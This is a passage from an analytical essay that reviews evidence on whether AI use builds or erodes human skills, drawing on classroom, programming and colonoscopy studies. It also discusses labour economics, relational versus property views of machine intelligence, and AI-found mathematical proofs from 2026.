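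The legal philosopher John Danaher raised two other difficulties in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The first is that a notepad fits neither of Krakauer's classes. Danaher thinks much better with one and never reaches the point where he can do without it, but it doesn't do his thinking for him. The second is that tools change the task itself. Someone with a to-do list has to write it, keep it and look at it instead of searching their memory. A psychologist who took away the list and tested their recall might conclude that they had lost an ability, while a flatmate would notice only that they now take the rubbish out on time.

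### One programmer, two ways of working

Suppose a programmer needs code that sorts a shop's orders by delivery date. She could ask a language model for all of it and paste in the result unread. Or she could write the code herself, ask the same model to find faults in it, and make the repairs on her own. The shop might end up with identical software. Guest's rows would come out roughly as follows:

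| Row | She delegates all the code | She asks for a critique | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | harmful if she is still learning | probably beneficial | a judgement about which skills matter, and to whom |
| Effect on cognition | deskilling, or a skill she never gains | reskilling | tests without AI, before and after, with a comparison group |
| Hidden labour | maximal | maximal | company records and workers' accounts |
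| Equivalence to a human | depends on the model | depends on the model | blind comparison with human coders and reviewers |
| Human in the loop | no one checks the code | she checks it herself | a record of who reviewed and changed what |
| Human input | a request | her code, her question and her repairs | saved prompts and drafts |
| Desired output | working code | a list of real faults | automatic tests, and code with known faults |

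Hidden labour is the same in both columns because the same people helped to train the model. If the label depended only on hidden labour, both ways of working would be displacement. The columns differ most clearly in the effect on her skill, and nobody can determine that effect by examining the finished software.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes a "substitute" mode, in which AI does the learner's practice, from a "complement" mode, in which the learner keeps practising with AI's help. Yao used the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The records didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly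 6% of the average gain.

He found no clear link of this kind among people who had also entered elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among newer users who reached the university contest, those who shifted further towards the same signs tended to have higher team scores, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds had screened out people who let AI practise for them. That is plausible, but programmers who have simply got better also solve problems at the first attempt. His study gives stronger support for testing people without AI than for applying any label to a particular programmer.

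Her starting point matters too, as it did with the calculator. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a paper on AI-dependent software engineering, rejects the popular idea that AI will do for coding what calculators did for mathematics. Someone who delegates before mastering the work never forms a theory of how the system fits together, so she can't criticise what the model produces. She is in the child's position, while an experienced engineer who delegates the same code may be closer to the numerate adult, at least for a while. The paper also warns against treating accepted code as a sign of understanding, because a tired or trusting reviewer will accept plausible code without understanding it.

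Usage records provide even less evidence about skill. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sorts conversations by how people work with it. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic counted a conversation as augmentation if the user was learning, working through a task in stages or getting feedback. Its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) defines automation as handing over a task with little or no further input. The programmer's request for all the code would count as automation and her request for a critique as augmentation, but neither category measures how her ability changed.

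The June report also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. Some 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated heavily to it were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that such self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists use a similar pair of terms for technology's effects on the demand for labour. A technology substitutes for labour when employers use it in place of workers, and complements labour when it makes workers' effort more valuable. The same technology often does both. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, points out that automation takes over some work but also raises output, which can increase the demand for labour.

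"Displacement" has a different meaning in economics. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use "displacement effect" for what happens when machines take over tasks that workers used to do. They conclude that automation always lowers labour's share of the value produced, and may lower the demand for labour. This effect can occur without anyone losing a skill, so an economist would count much of what Guest calls neutral replacement as displacement.

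A tool can also leave skills intact and still cut people's pay, which Guest's table doesn't cover. Suppose an electrician installs 100 metres of cable a day at $3 a metre and earns $300. An electric cable stripper lets her install 150 metres. If her competitors buy one too and the price falls to $1.80 a metre, she earns $270. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls the effect of such tools on workers ambiguous for this reason. It describes five types of technology and considers only one unambiguously good for workers. That type creates new tasks that need new expertise, as fibre-optic cable did for electricians.

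Acemoglu and colleagues imagine different AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One directs "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, making mechanics' training nearly worthless, which is also displacement in Guest's sense. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who still has to know the job. Guest would probably call that enhancement. The three economists are more cautious, because the tool would let junior mechanics do difficult jobs and might lower what senior ones can charge.

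They agree with her more closely about writing. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023. Both technologies save labour, but only AI threatened to devalue the writers' storytelling skill.

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can apply such labels in advance. He observes that education also spreads scarce expertise and weakens the position of those who already have it, yet nobody calls schools bad for workers. An AI tool for teachers might make good teachers better or let less qualified people do the job, and its designers can't be sure which. Guest's labels are also hard to apply before people have used the technology for long.

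Anthropic's workforce shows signs of both substitution and complementarity. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company produced more code per person as AI agents spread, while junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Managers now look more for judgement and autonomy than for technical expertise. This is one unusual firm describing the effects of its own product, and the hiring may have changed for other reasons. But if AI did play a part, it complemented existing engineers and substituted for some people who would otherwise have been hired. Guest's table has no obvious row for those applicants, who neither use the tool nor do the work behind it, and who miss the practice that senior engineers once had.

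## Whether using AI builds or weakens people's skills

In some experiments people who used AI were less capable afterwards, and in others they were more capable. The result seems to depend largely on whether they still did the part of the work they needed to learn. Guest needs this evidence to distinguish displacement from the other kinds of relationship.

People often confuse three outcomes when they argue about skill:

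- performance with the tool, such as a student's homework score with a chatbot's help;
- performance after the tool is gone, such as the same student's score in an exam hall;
- the ability to supervise the tool, such as noticing that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines a change in skill as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are a person's ability before and after a period of AI use, both measured without the tool. The quality of an essay written with AI therefore does not count toward either measurement.

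### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in an experiment on practising mathematics with AI, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on their own, and then they sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

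The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually gave the solution if a student asked for it. The third had a tutor that used the same model, but with hidden instructions to give hints and never the full answer. The instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the AI groups' scores calculated from the estimated effects.

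| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.421 (48% higher) | 0.267 (17% lower) |
| Tutor | 0.645 (127% higher) | 0.317 (no clear difference) |

The plain chatbot more likely hurt exam scores by letting students copy than by misleading them. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and they failed to catch arithmetic errors that they knew enough to notice. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But if its faulty methods had misled students, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, and Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of that. A more accurate chatbot would therefore probably not have helped them in the exam.

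The students misjudged how AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't. This is a reason to be careful with surveys like Anthropic's, in which most users said they learned more with AI.

GPT-4 had different effects under different instructions, so no single label for it could be right. The paper's title had changed to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by the time a journal published it in 2025. Someone who holds the property view could still treat the chatbot and the tutor as two products and label each one.

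The experiment also doesn't show which part of the tutor's design mattered, because it didn't test the tutor's hints separately from its access to the right answers. Students with the tutor did far better in practice, but they did no better in the exam than students with a textbook.

### The same assistant, used differently

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* The assistant had not clearly saved time, partly because some programmers spent up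 to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Four people had the assistant write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, the slowest group, kept asking it to check or fix their code and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the average for programmers without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%.

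A programmer who asks AI to critique her code could easily end up in the group that scored 24%, unless she works out the fixes herself. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the two who scored 86% may have just been more curious.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern with fractions. In one of their experiments, 585 adults first tried three easy problems alone. About half then had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, for 11 more problems. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three. People who had used AI solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for the rest. An earlier version produced a wider gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its exclusion rules had probably removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

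Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, although the two groups had started out about equal. People are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap more likely reflects missed practice and lost patience. In the earlier experiment, people who had just lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and people with a job or a grade at stake might have tried harder.

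### Experiments in which people gained

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool. This group scored 6.7 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3% on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote unaided were clearer and more relevant.

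Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and the researchers estimate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain. Knowing facts about blockchain is also different from being able to debug a program, so this result doesn't contradict the programming trial. The better essays are stronger evidence of a gain in skill.

The way students used AI seemed to matter here too. Those who had it explain concepts were still well ahead on the test a week later. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they wrote alone.

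Contractor and Reyes compare their result with those of 13 randomised experiments and report an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 57th percentile. Results varied widely. The plain chatbot in Turkey had an effect of −0.19 standard deviations, while an AI tutor based on a course textbook raised exam scores by 0.34. In an experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who had practised writing cover letters with AI did better a day later without it, by 0.41 standard deviations. They improved even though the AI had reduced their effort, possibly because it showed them good examples.

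One of the largest gains came from a trial, described by Fan, in which the AI coached people but did none of the task for them. The 968 participants practised responding with empathy while the AI assessed their attempts and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

Fan considers it a strong hypothesis, but not an established result, that people learn when they do the thinking and lose out when the machine does it. Researchers can assign someone a chatbot that gives hints, but they can't assign how much thinking that person does with it, and none of the experiments Fan reviewed randomised this. The case for judging each design separately is therefore good, while the case for judging each user separately is plausible but still rests mostly on comparisons between people who chose different methods.

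Results from ordinary schooling are harder to interpret. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports on a study of Chinese pupils in which scores on county-wide exams fell by about 23%, or 1.3 standard deviations, among those who had taken up generative AI. The estimated gap on the national entrance exams was much smaller, roughly 5 to 6%. A 23% drop would be extraordinary. Pupils who are losing interest in school may both start using AI and do worse in exams, and comparisons of this kind can't fully rule that out.

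### From handing over a task to missing its mistakes

Psychologists call the use of outside aids for mental work cognitive offloading. It can weaken a skill in several steps. For example, a programmer might start by sending every error message to an AI assistant.

Suppose a programmer starts relying on an AI assistant to fix errors. She first stops looking for their causes herself, so she gets less practice at recalling how the code works, guessing what went wrong and testing the guess. That practice is often unpleasant, but people tend to remember what they had to struggle to recall, a pattern psychologists call "desirable difficulties". As a result, she learns less about new code and gradually forgets what she knew about the old code. Eventually the assistant proposes a repair that hides an error instead of fixing it, and she approves it because she no longer has her own idea of what the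 repair should look like.

The evidence is best for the early steps. An older example of forgetting over years comes from accountants whose firm had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, the researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American.

The last step in the argument, that weaker skills lead to weaker supervision, has the least direct support. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come close to testing it, but the programmers did not have to review an AI's work and decide whether to accept it. People who have the skill can also fail to catch errors. The Turkish students could do arithmetic and still copied wrong sums. Supervision requires both the skill and the habit of using it, and that habit is hard to keep up when the machine is usually right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge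 described this problem in automated plants in 1983.

### Polish and Japanese colonoscopies

AI may affect the skills of people who already have them differently from those of people who are still learning. The best-known study of experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

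Four centres in Poland introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations done without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

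However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The patients were slightly younger, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The drop was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, which could partly be chance, since an unusually high rate over three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researchers also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

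It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time didn't cause the drop because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But that is also a reason to doubt that AI eroded those skills in that time. They attribute the drop to the doctors becoming less motivated and focused without AI. A lapse of attention could harm a patient just as badly, but doctors might recover from it much faster than from a lost skill.

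With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was higher than the 22.4% they found without AI after the software was introduced, but no higher than the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. If using AI made the doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI in the same clinics would exaggerate the software's benefit.

A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked the results for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection rates without AI did not fall over time, and doctors who started with high rates kept them. This study was also observational, but it was larger and much longer than the Polish one, so it deserves at least as much weight. Budzyń and colleagues later called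 their own work "hypothesis-generating". The Polish doctors were all veterans and the Japanese researchers left out examinations by novices, so neither result covers trainees, who may never acquire the skill.

### Specific skills and basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 article by the psychologists Cash, Kelly and two colleagues, argues that AI threatens specific skills more than general mental capacity. Skills such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane come from practice, so people who leave all the practice to a machine will probably fail to learn them or slowly lose them. Basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention, underlie many skills and are much harder to change.

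Their main evidence comes from research on brain training. People who practise a memory task usually get better at that task but not much better at anything else. The argument is that if even a lot of practice does little to raise basic abilities, a lack of practice may do little to lower them. On this view, the programmer could get worse at debugging without any decline in her attention or memory.

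The argument is reasonable but indirect, because an ability that a few weeks of training fail to improve could still weaken after decades of disuse. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to improve basic abilities modestly, and that nobody knows what years of offloading would do, especially to young children. The distinction between basic abilities and specific skills would also do little to reassure someone whose job depends on one of those skills.

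### When losing a skill is acceptable

Guest accepts that calculator users may forget long division, and few people would disagree. Suppose someone needs to divide 7,392 by 12 but presses the multiplication key by mistake, and the calculator shows 88,704. She can no longer do long division, but she knows the answer should be around 600, so she notices the error and tries again. The loss is acceptable because she can still check the calculator's answers with a simpler skill, estimation. She can also replace the calculator if it breaks, and the delay would rarely hurt anyone.

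Colonoscopy is a harder case. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot adenomas may redirect their attention to tasks such as examining the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the software switched off. The US Federal Aviation Administration has similarly recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails.

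The idea of reallocation is sensible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Until a study does, a hospital can't assume that a decline in one skill has allowed another to improve.

Bastani and colleagues doubt that ChatGPT is like a calculator, because it covers far more intellectual skills and often gives wrong answers. Wrong answers are now less of a concern, since newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. The breadth still matters, because a student can have the same chatbot do her algebra, essays and programming. A school that drops long division can still teach estimation, but a student who copies every answer learns neither, and the Turkish results suggest that she may not notice she isn't learning.

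## Whether intelligence belongs to the machine: rival accounts

Evidence about people's skills can't settle whether intelligence belongs to the machine. The Turkish students who practised with the plain GPT-4 chatbot did worse in the exam than students who used textbooks, and that would be true whether or not GPT-4 is intelligent.

Guest and other writers describe AI or intelligence as relational, but they mean different things by the word. Some think that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond. Others think that actions get their meaning during an interaction, that intelligence is social, or that moral standing comes from relationships. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Guest's definition of AI depends only on a weak version of the claim about observers.

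### Turing and the observer

The computing pioneer Alan Turing ended a 1948 report on machine intelligence with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we see something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. He thought that people who can explain and predict what it does are little tempted to see intelligence in it.

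Turing suggested an experiment in which a judge plays chess against an ordinary player and against a "paper machine", a person who chooses moves by following written rules as a computer would. He had tried something similar, and said the judge might find it quite hard to tell the two opponents apart. His better-known imitation game of 1950 replaced chess with conversation on almost any subject.

Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, takes "emotional" to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent. On a response-dependent theory of colour, for example, a tomato is red only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, so a description of the light it reflects is not a full account of its colour. On her reading of Turing, a computer likewise thinks if it appears to think to an average questioner in an unrestricted imitation game. Proudfoot denies that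 this makes intelligence a matter of opinion, because not every observer is qualified to judge and the machine's own properties still count.

Turing's sentence is weak evidence for this theory because it is about when people regard something as intelligent. People also misjudge the weight of large boxes, even though weight doesn't depend on the observer. The design of the imitation game is better evidence, since the result depends on whether the machine fools the questioner rather than on a score for set tasks. This makes a good case that Turing held the theory. But the theory has the odd consequence that a machine could stop passing the test without changing, because average people had learned more about how chatbots work.

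Guest's definition of AI also requires an observer, because it describes a relationship in which an artefact appears to do cognitive labour. Proudfoot's average questioner would give her a way to settle cases like the thermostat, which looks different to a householder and an engineer. But she can't adopt Proudfoot's whole theory, because it would make a sufficiently convincing chatbot intelligent.

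### Photocopiers, chatbots and markets

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people struggling with a photocopier. Its help system displayed instructions based on a built-in plan of what the user was trying to do. The system could detect only a few events, such as a button press, while the users could see the whole room and talk to each other. When an instruction came up again, users couldn't easily tell whether to repeat the step or correct a mistake. Suchman argued that people work out what an instruction means from the situation they are in, and that a plan made in advance can't do this for them.

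For *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Gulay, Picco and colleagues held three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers. Each researcher used a chatbot to summarise fictional interview transcripts and draft research questions, and later chose pictures to represent AI. What they said about the chatbot often didn't match how they treated it. People who approached it as a tool still dealt with it in ways that resembled a social exchange. One said that it adapts to what the user wants but "is not really any one thing". The participants had volunteered for workshops advertised as being about human–AI relationships, so they may have been unusually alert to the subject.

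Neither study shows that intelligence is a relationship. A calculator adds 47 and 85 the same way regardless of how its user feels about it, and Guest can define AI without any claim about how meaning arises. But she needs something like Suchman's approach to classify a relationship, because the same model can help or harm a student depending on how the student and the model interact.

A broader claim is that intelligence is social. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth and colleagues argue that the goal of building autonomous machines that match people "misconstrues the nature of intelligence" (quoted in Kulveit and colleagues), which they consider fundamentally social and relational. A surgeon, for example, relies on nurses, textbooks and lessons from several centuries of other people's mistakes. On this view, it is a mistake to test one machine against one person, because neither is the right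 unit for measuring intelligence.

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans apply a related idea to today's models in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They compare the models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of writing into a program that people can question. If the comparison is right, asking how intelligent a model is would be a little like asking how intelligent a market is.

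The comparison suits a model that mostly reproduces what people have written, but it is much less helpful for AlphaZero, which had no human games to condense. As with the raters' past work, the fact that an ability came from people doesn't determine where it is now.

Guest's definition doesn't require intelligence to be social, since someone alone on an island with an abacus would still be in an AI relationship. Her stronger claim, that AI "is humans" in disguise, does depend on some version of that idea.

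### Moral standing

A being has moral standing if others ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. Philosophers usually decide this by asking whether the being has some property, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. David Gunkel argues that this approach fails and that relational approaches should replace it. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that moral status grows through social practices.

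Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, build on both philosophers in a framework called RELATE. They think nobody can verify whether an AI system is conscious, so they base moral consideration on how people and the system relate. The framework has four tiers of assessment. They also want companies to carry out "relational impact assessments" of companion chatbots. They do not claim that any current system is conscious.

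One of their cases is Replika, a companion app. Italian regulators banned it in 2023 after users reported emotional dependence and grief, and a later study found that the company's abrupt changes to the chatbot's personality had harmed users' mental health. These harms are a good reason to assess such products, but they fell on the users, so a regulator could require the assessments without giving the chatbot any moral standing.

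Basing moral standing on relationships alone would also have strange results. A popular chatbot would matter more than an identical copy that nobody talks to, and a stray dog might matter less than a pet. Pasandi and Pasandi could avoid the second result by treating both relationships and suffering as grounds for moral concern.

Guest's definition does not concern moral standing, and she would probably resist this use of the word "relational". She thinks it is worse, not better, when lonely people mistake a chatbot for a person.

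### The case for the property view

The best argument for the property view is that an AI model's abilities stay with the model wherever it is used. If a company copies a model to computers in another country, where different people will use it, it will solve much the same problems there. If the company deletes every copy, the ability disappears, even though the users, raters and programmers remain. And if a hospital replaces one model with a better one and changes nothing else, the answers improve. These cases suggest that the ability belongs to the machine.

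Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this view into mathematics. They wanted a definition that would work for people, dogs, robots and programs, so they began with an agent that acts and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, its best strategy is always to guess one. A better agent would also keep track of the results, in case the coins were biased.

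Their measure adds up an agent's performance over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
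- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
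- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. People who answer 10 have chosen the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for doing the same.

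Suppose there were only two environments, one that rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down" and one that rewards it for winning at chess. The table gives them invented complexities of 2 and 5 bits, though a real description of chess would take far more than 5 bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess specialist's expected reward | Simple learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
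| Alternating | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.056 | 0.225 |

The specialist's score is 0.1 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32, or about 0.056. The learner's is 0.9 × 1/4, or 0.225, which is four times as high even though it never wins at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

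Legg and Hutter's formula includes environments and rewards that define goals, but no human user. The agent may be a person, since the definition doesn't concern what is inside it, but no person has to want what the agent achieves. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the definition "non-anthropocentric". Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since human brains are specialised for human senses.

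The measure has serious problems. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so any practical test must be an approximation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on decisions with missing data, supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The choice of reference computer causes more trouble. If another computer could describe chess in 2 bits and alternation in 5, the specialist would score 0.253 and the learner 0.028, reversing their order. A difference of a few bits is enough to do this, although Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little because changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. Hutter accepted the problem in a 2015 paper with Jan Leike, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which concluded that the measure is subjective. Somebody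 therefore has to choose the computer before any agent can have a score, though that person still isn't a user.

A supporter could include users by treating them as environments. The parent with the feverish child would supply the observations, the chatbot's replies would be its actions, and a good decision about the hospital would earn the reward. But describing a worried parent would take an enormous number of bits. If it took 1,000 bits more than describing the alternation game, the parent would count 2^1,000 times less, so a chatbot could fail every parent and still score almost as high. This may be acceptable in a definition of general ability, but a hospital would learn very little from the score.

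### Two mathematical results from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Researchers had wondered for decades whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The proof shows that they can, because a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that was about a century of combined running time. Live Science reported that a computer had checked the proof.

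*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains the invariant subspace problem, which an Anthropic model settled in December. A linear transformation might stretch or rotate a space. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such transformation keeps at least one line in place, and mathematicians use this to break complicated transformations into simpler parts. They wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces. The model found a transformation for which it doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

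These results are better evidence of ability than an exam score. An exam has an answer key, and a model may have seen similar questions in training, but nobody had a full solution to either problem for it to copy. The proofs are also correct whether or not the machine seems intelligent to anyone, which is a problem for a theory that makes intelligence depend on the observer. But the proofs don't show that the models reason as mathematicians do, so Guest's point about matching answers still holds.

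Guest's claim about science is harder to defend. She writes that some parts of cognition, "like the human practice of science", can't be automated. If this means only that machines can't take part in a human practice, it is true by definition. If it means that machines can't make scientific discoveries, the 2026 results contradict it for an important part of mathematics. Guest could answer that mathematics isn't science because it doesn't need experiments. That would protect the claim for biology, but the sources she cites don't rely on this distinction between mathematics and science.

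*How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* by Rich and colleagues (2021) models a scientist who observes some behaviour and tries to infer the process behind it. It proves that no efficient method can solve every case of this problem. Turing and Alonzo Church proved a similar result in 1936, that no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but the agents only needed to prove one statement. Human scientists also face problems they can't solve in general, and they make progress on the cases they can solve.

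Guest also cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued that knowing how to do something is more than knowing a set of rules. This is a good objection to programs whose makers wrote down every rule. It is weaker against models that learn from examples and trial and error, which is roughly how people acquire know-how.

### Who chose the problems and who understands the answers

Defenders of the relational view can point to the people involved. The Clay Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list of prize problems in 2000, and the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem statement. Mathematicians had already decided that an answer would matter when OpenAI's staff chose to run thousands of agents on the problem.

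Others had done much of the earlier work. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names Diego Córdoba, a former doctoral student of Fefferman's, and Córdoba's own former student Luis Martínez Zoroa as the story's two great protagonists. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles...* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected its announcement to acknowledge the Spanish researchers' contribution, and its headline quotes the claim "the method is ours". Euronews' *La IA y un método español hallan la clave de Navier-Stokes* (2026) credits both AI and a Spanish method.

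In *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, Ferreira (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a researcher who was working on a related proof, claims his sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, influenced the company's direction. OpenAI denies that his prompts could have influenced its model.

All this matters for credit, and it supports Guest's complaint that announcements about AI hide people's work. It has less bearing on whether the machine has an ability. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he also relied on other mathematicians' work and on a problem posed by someone else three centuries earlier. Nobody thinks this makes his ability a relationship, so the same kind of reliance shouldn't count against a model.

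Basing the relational reply on the choice of problems is also risky. People chose these two problems, but choosing a problem is cognitive labour like any other, and the claim that machines can't do it would need its own argument.

The need for human understanding gives the reply more support. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to understand a nearly incomprehensible proof. A proof checker can confirm every step without anybody seeing why the result is true. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that his profession's real task was to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to accumulate theorems. By that standard, the agents had done only part of the job. AI may well help with the rest, but an explanation succeeds only when somebody understands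 it, so testing the model alone could not show that an explanation had succeeded.

### Ability in the machine, usefulness in the relationship

These cases suggest a middle position, in which capability is a disposition of the machine, while usefulness and harm are relational. A disposition is what something would do in given conditions. Sugar in a sealed packet is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a calculator in a drawer can add 47 and 85, but whether it is useful or harmful depends on who uses it.

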